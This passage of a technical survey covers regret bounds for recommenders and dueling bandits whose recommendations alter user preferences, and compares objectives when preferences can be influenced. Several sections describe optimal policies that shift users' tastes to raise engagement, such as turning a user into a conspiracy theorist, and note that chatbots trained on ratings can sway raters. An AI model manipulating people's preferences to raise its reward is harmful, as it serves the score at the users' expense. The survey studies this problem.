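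The second term comes from moving the memory. If each step of gradient descent takes about T^c rounds, there are about T^(1−c) steps. The regret of gradient descent grows with the square root of the number of steps, and it is multiplied by the T^c rounds that each step takes. The result is T^c × T^((1−c)/2) = T^(1/2+c/2).

| c | Memory in rounds, if T is a million | Estimation term | Movement term |
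|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 32 | 178,000 | 5,600 |
| 0.5 | 1,000 | 32,000 | 32,000 |
| 0.75 | 32,000 | 5,600 | 178,000 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |

The best rate is T^(3/4), at c = 1/2. A shorter memory changes before the recommender can measure the scores accurately, while a longer one takes too long to steer. With a memory of 1,000 rounds, it takes about 2,300 new choices to make up 90% of what the user remembers. If the user forgets nothing and has already made 100,000 choices, it takes 900,000.

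At c = 1 the movement term is linear in T, and no algorithm can avoid this. If the rewards change halfway through the run, as in the earlier lower-bound examples, the preferences of a user with such a long memory can't change enough in the remaining rounds. Forgetting lets the recommender steer the user's preferences again after the rewards change, which it doesn't need to do when it competes only with the EIRD set.

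Brown and colleagues analyze a simpler version that shows how much regret comes from movement alone. The recommender knows the preference model and sees every item's reward, so the regret has no estimation term. Memory moves according to the user's choice probabilities instead of a random pick. If each round replaces at least a share θ of the memory, regret against the smoothed simplex is of order √(T/θ), leaving out its dependence on λ and φ. A memory of T^c rounds corresponds to θ = 1/T^c, so this bound equals the movement term, T^(1/2+c/2).

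Their method doesn't require smooth scores and allows θ to vary over time. They also give a general bound of order T^(3/4) for a decision-maker who knows how the system reacts but observes only its own loss.

These sublinear rates can be misleading for a real user, because they assume that a longer horizon comes with a longer memory. If the user's memory stays at m rounds, substituting m for T^c turns Agarwal and Brown's bound for the smoothed simplex into

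T/√m + √(mT)

As T grows, the average regret per round approaches 1/√m instead of zero. For a memory of m = 1,000 rounds, this is about 0.03 before multiplying by the large constants. The bound for the EIRD set levels off at 1/m^(1/4), or about 0.18 for the same memory.

### Very short memories

For some users with very short memories, no algorithm can do much better. Agarwal and Brown consider values of γ below 1/2, where the latest choice outweighs all earlier choices combined. The memory vector then encodes the exact order of the user's recent choices, and a smooth preference model can still assign very different scores to different orders.

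In this construction, each menu contains half of the items and only item 1 gives a reward. Item 1 always has a low score, so the recommender should fill the rest of the menu with other low-scoring items. Which items score low depends randomly on the user's recent choices. The recommender has to learn them separately for each sequence of choices, but it almost never sees the same sequence twice. Even one wrong item on the menu makes the user a third less likely to pick item 1.

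Regret is therefore linear for about n^(log n) rounds, a quasipolynomial number, which grows faster than any fixed power of n but more slowly than an exponential. With 1,024 items and γ = 1/4, the construction lasts for about 2 × 10^13 rounds. The benchmark is the uniform distribution, which belongs to the EIRD set and earns only 1/n per round, so the loss per round is small but still a substantial part of what the recommender could have earned.

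Scale-bounded preferences rule out this construction. For users with such preferences, Agarwal and Brown give an algorithm that works for any fixed γ below 1 and doesn't require smooth scores. It keeps one item on the menu for a long stretch and fills the other places with the items that have the smallest shares of the user's memory, so the user's choices settle on that one item. EXP3 picks the item for each stretch, as in the batch method described earlier.

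When each stretch lasts about T^(2/3) rounds, EXP3 contributes regret of order T^(5/6). Differences between the average rewards and their long-run values add another term of the same order. For a million rounds, T^(5/6) is 100,000.

This result requires the distribution of rewards to stay the same for at least about T^(2/3)/(1 − γ) rounds at a time. With γ = 1/2 and a million rounds, that is 20,000 rounds. It also uses φ = 3λk³σ⁶ and requires λ to be at least σ²k/n. With menus of five items, the smoothed simplex then contains distributions other than the uniform one only if the catalog has more than 1,875 items, even when σ = 1.

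### Why larger targets need special preferences

The NP-hardness result described earlier is why targets larger than the EIRD set need an assumption such as scale-boundedness. With 101 items and menus of five, the best self-sustaining distribution in its hard examples gives the only rewarding item between about 21% and 47% of the choices, depending on the network that the example encodes. (The minimum score printed in the proof doesn't give these percentages, but a minimum of 1/(k + 1) does.)

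In these examples, item 1's score can jump when another item's share of memory crosses 1/n, so the theorem doesn't directly cover smooth preferences. Very steep but smooth scores would probably be just as hard.

The table lists the guarantees for the menu model, leaving out logarithms and all factors other than T and θ.

| Source | User's memory | Main assumptions | Target | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
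| Agarwal and Brown, 2022 | All choices count equally | Locally learnable scores of at least k²/n | EIRD set, with optional minimum entropy | T^(3/4) |
| Agarwal and Brown, 2024 | At least T^c rounds, 0 < c ≤ 1 | Smooth scores of at least k/n | EIRD set | T^(1−c/4) |
| Agarwal and Brown, 2024 | T^c rounds, 0 < c < 1 | Smooth, scale-bounded scores | Smoothed simplex | T^(1−c/2) + T^(1/2+c/2) |
| Agarwal and Brown, 2024 | Fixed length | Scale-bounded scores, rewards that rarely change | Smoothed simplex | T^(5/6) |
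| Agarwal and Brown, 2024 | Very short (γ below 1/2) | Smooth scores only | EIRD set | Linear up to about n^(log n) rounds |
| Brown and colleagues | At least a share θ replaced per round | Known preferences, visible rewards for all items | EIRD set, or smoothed simplex for scale-bounded scores | √(T/θ) |

### From theorems to recommenders

All of these results are theorems, and none of the three papers tests its algorithms on real users. In *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026) report that methods that treat recommendation as a long-run decision problem are also largely experimental across the field, and that most platforms still rank items by predicted engagement.

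Field tests would have to check several assumptions. The recommender must know how quickly the user forgets. Agarwal and Brown explain that a lower limit on γ is enough for the EIRD set, but their other algorithms use the exact value of γ. Every item must also keep a minimum chance of selection, however little the user likes it. A platform would also have to accept a learning phase in which it deliberately shows items the user has rarely chosen.

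Some recent work on menus still assumes fixed preferences. *The Revenue Cost of Inference in Online Assortment Optimization* (2025) studies a seller who wants to earn revenue and also measure differences in revenue between menus. It assumes that the choice probabilities for a given menu are the same in every round. In *Optimal Exploration of New Products under Assortment Decisions* (2026), choices change because customer reviews gradually reveal the quality of a new product. A recommender in that setting can affect what customers know about a product, but not their tastes.

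Combining data from many users could supply the rounds that one person can't. But the recommender would first have to learn which users react to repetition in the same way. Agarwal and Brown's 2022 paper leaves open the case of several users with related preferences.

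## Pairwise comparisons that change the user's next state

A duel is a menu of two items. In the menu model, an item's reward is separate from the user's preferences, but in a dueling bandit, the comparisons determine which item is best. If past recommendations change the results of the comparisons, they also change which item is best.

Suppose that item A beats item B with probability

v² / (v² + (1 − v)²)

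where v is A's share of the user's past choices. At v = 0.6, A wins about 69% of duels, so its share tends to rise. At v = 0.4, it wins about 31%, and its share tends to fall. The items are evenly matched at v = 0.5, but this balance is unstable, because a change of 1 percentage point in A's share there changes its chance of winning by about 2 points. This is the urn model described earlier with α = 2.

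If each item starts with one past choice and both are shown in every round, the probability that A wins every duel is 1/2 × 4/5 × 9/10 × 16/17 and so on, or about 27%. The same is true of B, so more than half of the time one of the items never loses. In the remaining cases, one item still wins every duel after some point. Two recommenders that start with identical users can therefore find opposite winners, each with plenty of data to support its answer.

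If a dueling algorithm commits to A by showing it on both sides of every duel, the user can choose only A, v rises, and A becomes the Condorcet winner. B becomes the winner if the algorithm commits to B instead. Regret against the current winner is zero in both cases, so the usual regret doesn't help to choose between A and B.

Policy regret is hard to apply here because it compares rewards from two different histories. A duel compares two items shown to the same user at the same time, so it cannot compare A after a year of showing the user A with B after a year of showing the user B.

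### Following a winner that changes

Research on dueling bandits with changing preferences is mostly about how quickly an algorithm can find the new winner. Saha and colleagues measure regret against the best fixed item by Borda score. Their algorithm, Dueling-EXP3, draws both items independently from the same probabilities and corrects each observed win for how likely that pair was. It also mixes in uniformly random choices so that no pair becomes too rare. These choices add regret but make the estimates less noisy, and the best balance gives the K^(1/3)T^(2/3) rate mentioned earlier.

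The problem is easier when one item's average Borda score stays ahead of all others by at least Δ throughout the run. With K items, regret is then of order K/Δ², up to logarithms, compared with K/Δ in an ordinary bandit. For ten items and a gap of 0.1, these expressions equal 1,000 and 100.

In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) run two copies of EXP3 against each other. One picks the left item, the other picks the right item, and each receives a reward when its item wins. Each copy gives every item a small share of the total weight in every round, so an item that used to lose can recover quickly when preferences change. If the benchmark consists of S stretches with one item each and S is known beforehand, regret is of order √(SKT), up to logarithms. If S is unknown, the bound grows in proportion to S instead of √S.

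*ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022) removes this requirement and counts only changes in the Condorcet winner. If two losing items swap places in every round, the matrix changes T − 1 times but the winner stays the same. The algorithm drops items that have done badly and, at random times, brings all items back for a trial period in case a dropped item has improved. If it has dropped every item, it starts again.

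Some changes of winner hardly matter, because an item that has lost first place may still be nearly as good. Suk and Agarwal (2023) show in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* that regret can't, in general, depend only on significant shifts, which occur once every item has built up substantial regret. In one of their examples, a coin toss in each round decides whether item 1 is certain to beat item 3 or certain to lose to it. Item 2 almost ties with both, so always showing it would be safe. But every duel looks like a coin toss on average, so the algorithm can't tell which item is safe. Regret over T rounds is at least T/8 in the worst case, even though no significant shift occurs.

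Two conditions rule out such cases. Suppose item 1 ranks above item 2, and item 2 above item 3. The first condition requires item 1's margin over item 3 to be at least as large as both its margin over item 2 and item 2's margin over item 3. The second requires that margin to be no larger than the sum of the other two. The example violates the second condition because that sum is tiny, yet item 1 sometimes beats item 3 with certainty. Both conditions hold in many models where each item has a hidden quality and the user usually picks the better one.

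The Borda winner needs no such conditions. In *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, Suk and Agarwal (2024) achieve the best possible rate without knowing how many significant shifts there will be. The rate is of order (SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3), which is the total regret over S equal stretches of the run, each with regret of order K^(1/3)(T/S)^(2/3).

The table leaves out logarithms. S is the number of stretches between the changes that each paper counts.

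| Source | Benchmark | Changes counted | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saha and colleagues | Best fixed item by Borda score | None | K^(1/3)T^(2/3) |
| Saha and Gupta | Any sequence of items | Switches in the sequence, known beforehand | √(SKT) |
| Kleine Buening and Saha | Current Condorcet winner | Changes of winner | K√(ST) |
| Suk and Agarwal, 2023 | Current Condorcet winner, under the two conditions | Significant shifts | √(SKT) |
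| Suk and Agarwal, 2024 | Current Borda winner | Significant shifts | (SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3) |

None of these five papers models an effect of past duels on later preferences. The four later papers let the preference matrices change adversarially or arbitrarily, but they measure regret on the matrices that occurred, not on those that other duels would have led to.

Like the budget V for drifting rewards, S can depend on what the recommender shows. Suppose the user in the opening example has chosen A 60 times out of 100. If the recommender shows B on both sides of 21 duels, A's share falls below one half and B becomes the winner.

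### Duels that lead to different states

*From Dueling Bandits to Episodic MDPs* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2026) models sessions in which the pair of items shown to a user affects the rest of the session. It uses a Markov decision process (MDP), in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state is the user's current situation, and the action is an ordered pair of items. There are S states, K items and T episodes of H steps each.

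1. Before the first episode, the environment fixes a preference matrix for every state in every episode.
2. Each episode begins in the same state. The recommender chooses a policy, which gives the probability of showing each pair in each state.
3. At each step, the recommender sees the state, shows a pair and learns which item won.
4. The user moves to a next state. The probabilities depend on the current state and the pair shown, but not on which item won.

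An item's loss in a state is one minus its Borda score in that state, except that the random opponent can be the item itself, which counts as a duel won with probability 1/2. The loss of a pair is the average of its two items' losses. The recommender never observes this loss, because the loss depends on duels against items that are not on the screen.

Regret compares the recommender's total loss with the total loss that the best fixed policy would have had in the states it would have reached. This is a form of policy regret within each episode. It includes the benefit of steering the user to a better state, even if the pair that does so has a high loss at first.

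### Planning how often to visit each state

Tsuchiya and colleagues choose an occupancy measure rather than searching for a good policy directly, because changing the policy in one state affects how often the user reaches all later states. An occupancy measure lists the probability of reaching each state and showing each pair there. If the user reaches a state in 40% of episodes and the recommender shows a certain pair there a quarter of the time, the entry for that state and pair is 0.1.

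The expected loss of an episode is then the sum of each entry of the occupancy measure times its loss. The possible occupancy measures are those that satisfy linear equations requiring the probability of arriving in each state to equal the total probability of the pairs shown there. In each episode, the algorithm picks the occupancy measure with the lowest estimated loss so far, with an entropy term that keeps it from settling on a few pairs too soon. It then recovers a policy by dividing each entry by the probability of reaching its state.

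To estimate the losses, the algorithm sometimes compares a pair of items drawn uniformly at random. If the left item loses, its estimated loss is K, and all other estimates are 0. As in EXP3, the estimates are correct on average, because each item is on the left with probability 1/K. The algorithm also has to correct for how rarely it reaches the state and makes a random comparison there.

Dueling-EXP3's method of drawing the two items independently doesn't work here. Suppose a policy shows item 1 against itself half the time and item 2 against itself the other half. Independent draws with the same frequencies would show item 1 on the left and item 2 on the right a quarter of the time. The policy never shows that pair, and it might send the user to a different state.

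Tsuchiya and colleagues therefore build the random comparisons into the plan. They optimize only over policies that make a uniformly random comparison with probability at least ρ in every state, so users reach each state with the planned probability. If the recommender added random comparisons after planning, users would reach some states more or less often than planned.

This is important for states that users rarely reach. If a user reaches a state with probability q, the estimates there have a mean square of up to K/(ρq), which can be enormous. But that state also has weight q in the regret bound, so q cancels and each state contributes at most K/ρ. The bound on total regret is

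H log(SK²)/η + ηSKT/(2ρ) + ρH²T

where η is the step size. The first term is the price of starting without information, and the second comes from noise in the estimates. The third covers the random comparisons. There are about ρH of them in an episode, and each can put the user in a worse state for up to H steps. Choosing η and ρ to balance the terms gives regret of order

(H³SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

up to a logarithmic factor. Regret also can't exceed HT, since the loss is at most 1 per step.

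If the pair shown doesn't affect the next state, a random comparison loses at most 1 instead of H. Each state is then a separate dueling bandit. With HT steps spread evenly over S states, the total is S × K^(1/3)(HT/S)^(2/3), or

(H²SK)^(1/3) T^(2/3)

The effect of duels on later states therefore multiplies regret by H^(1/3), which is 2 for episodes of eight steps. With 100 states, ten items and a million episodes, the rate is 800,000 with this effect and 400,000 without it. The maximum loss is 8 million.

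### When informative duels lead to worse states

Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid the extra factor in general, using an example that divides the items into a good half and a bad half. Good items beat bad ones 90% of the time, and items within the same half are evenly matched. In some states, one good item beats the bad items slightly more than 90% of the time. Duels between two good items give no information about which one it is, so the recommender has to show that item against a bad one to identify it.

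In the first part of each episode, any pair that contains a bad item sends the user into a series of penalty states that lasts until the episode ends. All items are evenly matched in these states, so every pair has a loss of 0.5 and the duels give no information about which items are better. Users who never see a bad item stay in states where a good pair has a loss of about 0.3 if there are as many good items as bad ones.

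In an eight-step episode, a duel between a good item and a bad one adds about 0.2 to the loss immediately and another 0.8 to 1.2 over the rest of the episode, depending on how early it happens. If duels didn't affect the next state, it would add only the first 0.2.

Let ε be the special item's small advantage. Finding the item in one state takes about K/ε² informative duels, which add about HK/ε² to the regret. Not finding it adds about ε per visit. If users visit the state N times, the problem is hardest when ε makes HK/ε² equal to εN, so the regret in that state is of order (HK)^(1/3)N^(2/3). The full example repeats this problem in about a quarter of the states, each visited around HT/S times, so the total regret is again of order (H³SK)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

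In an ordinary Borda bandit, the recommender may also have to show bad items to find the best one, but a bad item causes a loss only in the duel where it is shown.

### Computing time and unknown transitions

The algorithm solves an optimization problem over all states in every episode. Tsuchiya and colleagues also give a faster algorithm that updates each state separately with a simple formula. It adds a bonus for pairs that lead to rarely visited states, where the estimates are poor. The main term of its regret bound is larger by a factor of H^(1/3)K^(2/3), which is about 9 for H = 8 steps and K = 10 items.

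In simulations of the example above with three steps, six states and six items, the slower algorithm's regret grew like T^0.65, close to the predicted 2/3 power. The faster algorithm's exponent was 0.78 overall but fell to 0.72 over the longest runs.

These results assume that the recommender knows how each pair affects the next state. If it doesn't, the bound for the slower algorithm gains two terms, HSK√T and HS⁴K². Both matter less as T grows, but the S⁴ factor makes the second very large. With 100 states and ten items, it alone exceeds the maximum possible loss until there have been 10 billion episodes.

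### How well the model fits a lasting user

The model suits a service where many people arrive in similar circumstances and each stays for a short session. Each visitor is one episode, and T is the number of visitors. The model is less suited to a single long-term user.

**The recommender has to observe the state.** A user's tastes and boredom are hidden, so the recommender would have to use something it can record, such as past choices. With ten items, there are 10^5 = 100,000 possible sequences of the last five choices. The regret bound is below the maximum loss only when the number of episodes, T, is larger than SK, which is a million here, even ignoring constants and logarithms. At one session a day, a million episodes would take more than 2,700 years. Reducing average regret to 0.1 per step would take a billion episodes.

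The theory also counts the same history at two different steps as two states, which can multiply these figures by up to H. No algorithm can improve the rate in the worst case. But the model treats all 100,000 histories as unrelated. Real users probably react similarly to similar histories, so an algorithm that used this similarity might need far less data.

A state that records the user's past choices also doesn't quite fit the rule for moving between states, which depends on the pair shown and stays the same in every episode. The user's choice depends on their preferences, so the probabilities of reaching each next state would change whenever the preferences do. Recording the last five pairs shown would fit the rule exactly, but with ten items there are 10 billion such histories.

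**Every episode starts from the same state.** This may suit a listener's boredom with a song, which can fade overnight, but not a taste acquired over a year. Treating the user's whole time on the service as one episode avoids the restart, but T, the number of episodes, is then 1, and the bound allows the maximum loss at every step.

**The preference sequence is fixed in advance.** The user's preferences in a given state may differ between day 1 and day 100, but not because of what the recommender showed on day 50. Past recommendations can affect the user only through the state, and only until the episode ends.

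**The loss measures an item's appeal relative to the other items.** If a user likes all items equally, every pair has a loss of 0.5, whether the user loves them all or hates them all. Under the rule for A and B at the start of this section, showing A on both sides has a loss of 0.5 when A makes up half of the user's past choices, about 0.40 when it makes up 60%, and 0.25 when it makes up all of them. A recommender can therefore reduce its loss by making the user's choices more one-sided, and concentrating them on B works just as well.

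### Comparing long-run outcomes

Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, study a model without restarts. Their preference function can compare actions taken in different states, so in principle it can compare showing A to a user who is used to A with showing B to a user who is used to B. They look for a policy that does at least as well as any other when the function compares the two policies' long-run behavior. Under their assumptions, such a policy always exists and depends only on the current state. A linear program can find it in time polynomial in the number of states and actions.

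The method uses one fixed preference function as its objective and has no regret bound for a recommender that learns from a changing user. It also requires comparisons that ordinary duels don't provide, since a user choosing between two films is in only one state.

The guarantees also require that every policy with a fixed choice in each state leads to a single long-run pattern, wherever the user starts. The rule for A and B violates this requirement even if the user remembers only the last five choices. If the recommender always shows both items, a user whose last five choices were all A will choose A forever, and the same holds for B.

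## Which preferences to optimise when recommendations alter them

Policy regret compares policies on the histories they would have produced, but it requires a reward that is already specified. If a policy changes what the user likes, someone still has to decide whether the reward should reflect the user's old tastes or the new ones. Regret is well defined either way, and the two choices can produce opposite rankings of the policies, so a better benchmark can't settle which to use.

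### Two policies and six objectives

Suppose a user scores items from 0 to 10. Policy N leaves the user's taste unchanged, and its items score 6 on average. Policy S shows mostly thrillers, which the user comes to like. Its items score 3 on average by the user's initial taste and 9 by the changed taste. By the changed taste, N's items would score 4.

In the table, x_t is the item in round t, u_t is the user's taste in that round, and r(x, u) is the score of item x under taste u. All scores are averages over the run.

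| Objective | Formula | N | S | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement as it occurs | r(x_t, u_t) | 6 | 9 − 6f | S if f < 1/2 |
| Initial preferences | r(x_t, u_0) | 6 | 3 | N |
| Final preferences | r(x_t, u_T) | 6 | 9 | S |
| Preferences under a reference policy | r(x_t, u_t^ref) | 6 or 4 | 3 or 9 | N or S |
| Improvement by both tastes | at least as good as N by each | passes | fails, since 3 < 6 | N |
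| Penalty on induced shift | r(x_t, u_t) − w[r(x_t, u_t) − r(x_t, u_0)] | 6 | 9 − 6w | S if w < 1/2 |

f is the share of rounds before the taste changes, w is the weight of the penalty, and u_t^ref is the taste the user would have had under some other policy. The last row applies when the taste changes at once.

In the final-preferences row, S scores 9 and N scores 6, but the two scores come from different tastes. Part of such a 3-point gap could arise because the changed user scores everything higher. If the changed user would also give N a 9, S would only have made the user easier to please.

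### When changing the user pays

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies this choice in a Markov decision process where actions can change both the state and the user's reward function. It compares eight objectives, including versions of every objective in the table except the penalty on induced shift.

The argument for optimising engagement as it occurs is that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it. Recommenders that maximise total clicks over a long run use this objective implicitly. But a recommender can score higher on this objective by changing the user's preferences. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy videos, and the first one has a reward of −100. Watching it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each later video then has a reward of 100. The total reward is positive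 in any run of more than two rounds.

Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for settings with two possible tastes, no randomness and no way back to the first taste. If the best long-run average after the change exceeds the best average without it, every optimal policy changes the user's taste once the horizon is long enough. In the example of N and S, suppose the change takes 30 rounds. S earns 3 points per round less than N during those rounds and 3 more per round afterwards, so its total is higher after round 60.

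A short horizon removes this incentive but can create another. A recommender that plans only one round ahead will choose clickbait because it ignores the later loss of trust, which a longer horizon would take into account. Carroll and colleagues conclude that no horizon is safe for every kind of influence.

One reason to optimise final preferences is that people can often judge an experience better afterwards. Someone may hate the first hour of an opera and be glad they stayed. But this objective ignores everything the user objected to along the way. Under this objective, Bob's case needs only one round, because he judges the first video after it has changed him. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in training chatbots on people's ratings, since a persuasive answer can change the rater's judgment.

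### Judging by a taste the recommender can't change

If the initial taste sets the reward, the recommender gains nothing by making the user easier to please. This choice also respects what the user originally asked for, but it can lock the user in. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the platform measures his taste. The best policy then keeps showing him conspiracy videos and, if he loses interest, steers him back to them. Measuring his taste again every year may not help, because a locked-in user will give the same answers.

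The recommender may also change the user as a side effect. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even though he would hate being one. An assistant that optimises his initial preferences would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him at it. He would be miserable from then on, but the objective gives his misery no weight.

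To allow for personal growth, a platform could evaluate policies by the tastes that the user would have developed without the recommender. In the example, N is better by 6 to 3 if the user would have kept their initial taste. If they would have come to like thrillers anyway, S is better by 9 to 4. If the probability of that is p, S is better whenever p is above 3/8, so choosing between the policies requires an estimate of this counterfactual probability.

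The objective also depends on what "without the recommender" means. A user who searched for films on their own might develop a different taste from one who saw a list of bestsellers, and neither is obviously the neutral case. Whichever case is the reference, the objective does not reward a recommender for helping users develop better tastes than they would have had without it.

Under a stricter rule, the platform maximizes engagement but must let tastes evolve exactly as they would under the reference policy. In most of the examples in Carroll and colleagues' paper, the only policy that satisfies this rule is to do nothing. A platform could instead treat one set of tastes as correct, such as those the user would have if better informed, but someone at the platform would have to decide what those are.

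### Improvement by every taste

Carroll and colleagues propose a rule that avoids choosing between tastes. A policy is acceptable only if it does at least as well as inaction by every taste that the user could come to have:

expected total r(x_t, u) under the policy ≥ expected total r(x_t, u) under inaction, for every reachable u

The recommender picks an acceptable policy for which no other acceptable policy scores higher by one taste without scoring lower by another. If N is inaction, S is unacceptable, but a third policy that scored 7 by the initial taste and 5 by the changed taste would be acceptable, since N scores 6 and 4.

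This rule allows influence that the user would welcome both before and after it happens. Its weakness is that it can be too cautious. Bob's two tastes conflict over conspiracy videos, so inaction is the only acceptable policy for him. The rule also counts every taste that some policy could produce, even if the policy under consideration never would. A strange taste that only heavy manipulation could create can therefore block a mild improvement. The platform could exclude such tastes, but then it would be making the judgment that the rule was meant to avoid.

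The numbers alone don't determine which preferences should count. Bob's rewards could equally describe someone who dreads exercise until they take it up, and many people would want an assistant to encourage that person to exercise. Carroll and colleagues therefore doubt that any formula based only on rewards and transitions can identify the right objective in every case.

### A simulated penalty on induced shift

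Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, had already tested a compromise. Their recommender scores the items that users choose by the users' current taste, their initial taste, and the taste they would have had if a recommender had shown them items at random. It maximizes the sum of the three scores. Because the scores have equal weight, this is the same as maximizing engagement minus one third of the shift from the initial taste and one third of the shift from the taste under random recommendations. If random recommendations would have left the taste unchanged, S totals 9 + 3 + 3 = 15 in the example and N totals 18.

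The test used simulated users because nobody can observe a real user's taste directly. Each taste was a direction on a circle, and all users started near 130°. Users near 80° and 270° chose more predictably, which let a recommender get more engagement from them. Users also gradually moved toward tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Because these settings gave the recommender an incentive to shift users' tastes, the experiment doesn't show how often real platforms have that incentive.

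| Recommender | Engagement | Score by initial taste | Score by taste under random items | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks one round ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Plans for the long run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans for the long run, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Long-run planning raised engagement by 31% by recommending items that users would have scored at about zero under their initial tastes. With the penalty, tastes stayed much closer to both references. The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, which the paper calls slight. The higher sum is weak evidence of a better outcome, since the penalized recommender was trained to maximize that sum.

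The penalty is also not a true distance between tastes, because it can become a bonus. This happens in the last row, where users liked the items less (5.28) than they would have with their initial taste (6.21). The formula would therefore not protect the unhappy poet, since it gives a bonus even when users have changed for the worse from their own point of view.

A real platform would have to estimate all three scores. Carroll and colleagues trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories to predict what users would choose next, and inferred users' tastes through an assumed link between taste and choice. The network could then simulate users under a new recommender. Its estimates ranked the recommenders correctly, but the size of the errors varied. For two recommenders trained inside this simulation, the estimated sum was 15.15 with the penalty (true value 15.52) and 7.17 without it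 (true value 3.36). The estimate was much too high for the recommender that changed users more, possibly because the training data contained few histories like the ones that recommender produced.

Showing items at random also influences users' preferences. In this simulation, it moved tastes toward the opposite side of the circle from where engagement-maximizing recommenders moved them. Using random recommendations as a reference for "natural" change is a choice that the experiment can't justify.

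### Users who are finding out what they like

A score can rise without the user's taste changing. If the user in the example would always have enjoyed thrillers but had never seen one, the initial score of 3 was wrong, 9 is correct, and S is better by the taste the user had all along. The clicks could be identical whether the user's taste changed or not.

The experiments described earlier, which give similar users different histories and then compare their choices, can separate the two cases only if every user first learns about the whole range of items. Otherwise, a lasting difference between the groups could arise because they had learned about different items.

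When tastes are stable, the objective is clear, but the recommender has to learn from a user who is still discovering what they like. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (2021), the user only accepts or rejects each item, and sometimes accepts one out of curiosity. The paper's algorithm finds the best item with probability at least 1 − δ after a number of recommendations of order 1/δ. Cutting the chance of error from 1% to 0.1% therefore takes up to ten times as many recommendations. In an ordinary bandit, the number usually grows only like log(1/δ).

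*Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) extends this to pairwise choices. Each item has d features, and its true value to the user is a fixed weighted sum of them. The user doesn't know the weights and estimates them from the items they have tried, so they can reliably judge only similar items. They may also favor or avoid unfamiliar items.

The algorithm keeps an ellipsoid (a stretched ball) of possible weights. Each choice between two items rules out part of the ellipsoid. Before relying on a choice, the algorithm checks whether the user has enough experience for that choice to be informative. If not, it shows items with the features the user knows least. Late in the run, it stops exploring and shows only the item it estimates to be best.

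Regret, measured by the true weights, is of order d²T^(1/2+γ), up to logarithmic factors, where γ describes how slowly the user learns and how erratically they explore. γ is close to 0 for a user who learns about as well as a good statistical method. When γ is 1/2, the user may never learn, in which case the recommender can't either. With ten features and a million rounds, the rate is 100,000 for γ near 0 and 3.2 million for γ = 1/4, which is too large to be useful over that many rounds. No algorithm can improve on order d√T, so the dependence on T is nearly optimal when γ is small. The guarantee also requires a very rich catalog, with an item close to almost any combination of features.

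The algorithm's exploration helps a user with stable tastes judge for themselves. But if the platform ran it on a user whose tastes were changing, the algorithm's final estimate would describe tastes that the recommendations had helped to create.

In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) ask how much an observer can infer about such a user's preferences without choosing what the user sees. The answer depends on how the user makes mistakes.

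Suppose first that the user's regret is sublinear, so they settle on the best item. The observer can predict that the user's last choice is best, and its total loss is at most 1 more than the bound on the user's regret. But the observer can't learn how much the user likes anything else. Someone who always picks thrillers may love them and hate documentaries, or may like both equally. Both kinds of user make the same choices, so no method can tell them apart.

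The observer can learn more from a user who keeps choosing worse items occasionally. In the paper's other model, the probability of choosing an item is proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), where β measures how consistently the user picks what they think is best. If thrillers get 60% of choices and documentaries 20%, the observer estimates the difference in reward as log(3)/β, or about 0.55 for β = 2. If the user's errors add up to order √T, the observer's errors add up to order √(T log T), so the observer's average error tends to zero.

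This requires knowing β, is unreliable for items the user almost never chooses, and reveals only differences between rewards. Unlike this passive observer, a recommender can leave the favorite off the menu and see which of the remaining items the user prefers.

### Impulse and considered choice

Engagement may be the wrong reward even when the user's taste is stable and the user knows it well. People often spend the most time on things they don't value most. The 9 for policy S might measure minutes watched that the user later regrets.

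*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) divides each response into two parts. The user makes a considered choice about whether to open an item, but impulse determines how long they stay. The recommender tries to maximize time spent and updates its beliefs about the user after each response.

Suppose a user values a tempting video at 4 and a useful one at 5. They watch the useful video for 10 minutes and the tempting one, if they open it, for 30. A recommender that maximizes watch time will show the tempting video unless the user opens it less than a third of the time, because its average watch time is then below 10 minutes.

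Whether this user can steer the recommender cheaply depends on everyone else. If enough users have the same interests and refuse the tempting video often enough, the recommender starts with the useful one, and nobody has to give anything up. If most of the others want the tempting video, the user has to turn it down when it appears. They lose 4 points now and gain 1 point in every later round. This is worthwhile only if they look far enough ahead:

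effective horizon > value of the useful item / (value of the useful item − value of the tempting item)

In this case, users must care about more than 5 rounds. If the tempting video were worth 4.9, they would have to care about more than 50. Users with shorter horizons keep opening the video, and the recommender keeps showing it to them.

A button that signals disinterest can make steering easier, even if clicking it is slightly annoying. With the button, the user can open the tempting video up to a third of the time and still reveal what they want. If each click loses the user 0.1 points, the required horizon falls from 5 rounds to about 3.8.

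Shirali assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the recommender knows how each type of user behaves. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. A button also helps only if the platform acts on it, even when doing so reduces viewing time.

### Stability, variety and harm

Some researchers leave the choice of reward open and try to limit what a recommender does to its users. Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, show why maximizing enjoyment alone is unsatisfying when liking reinforces itself. They describe the user's taste p and each item q as directions, and the user's enjoyment is the product p·q, between −1 and 1. Showing the item moves the taste to

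p + η(p·q)q, rescaled to length 1

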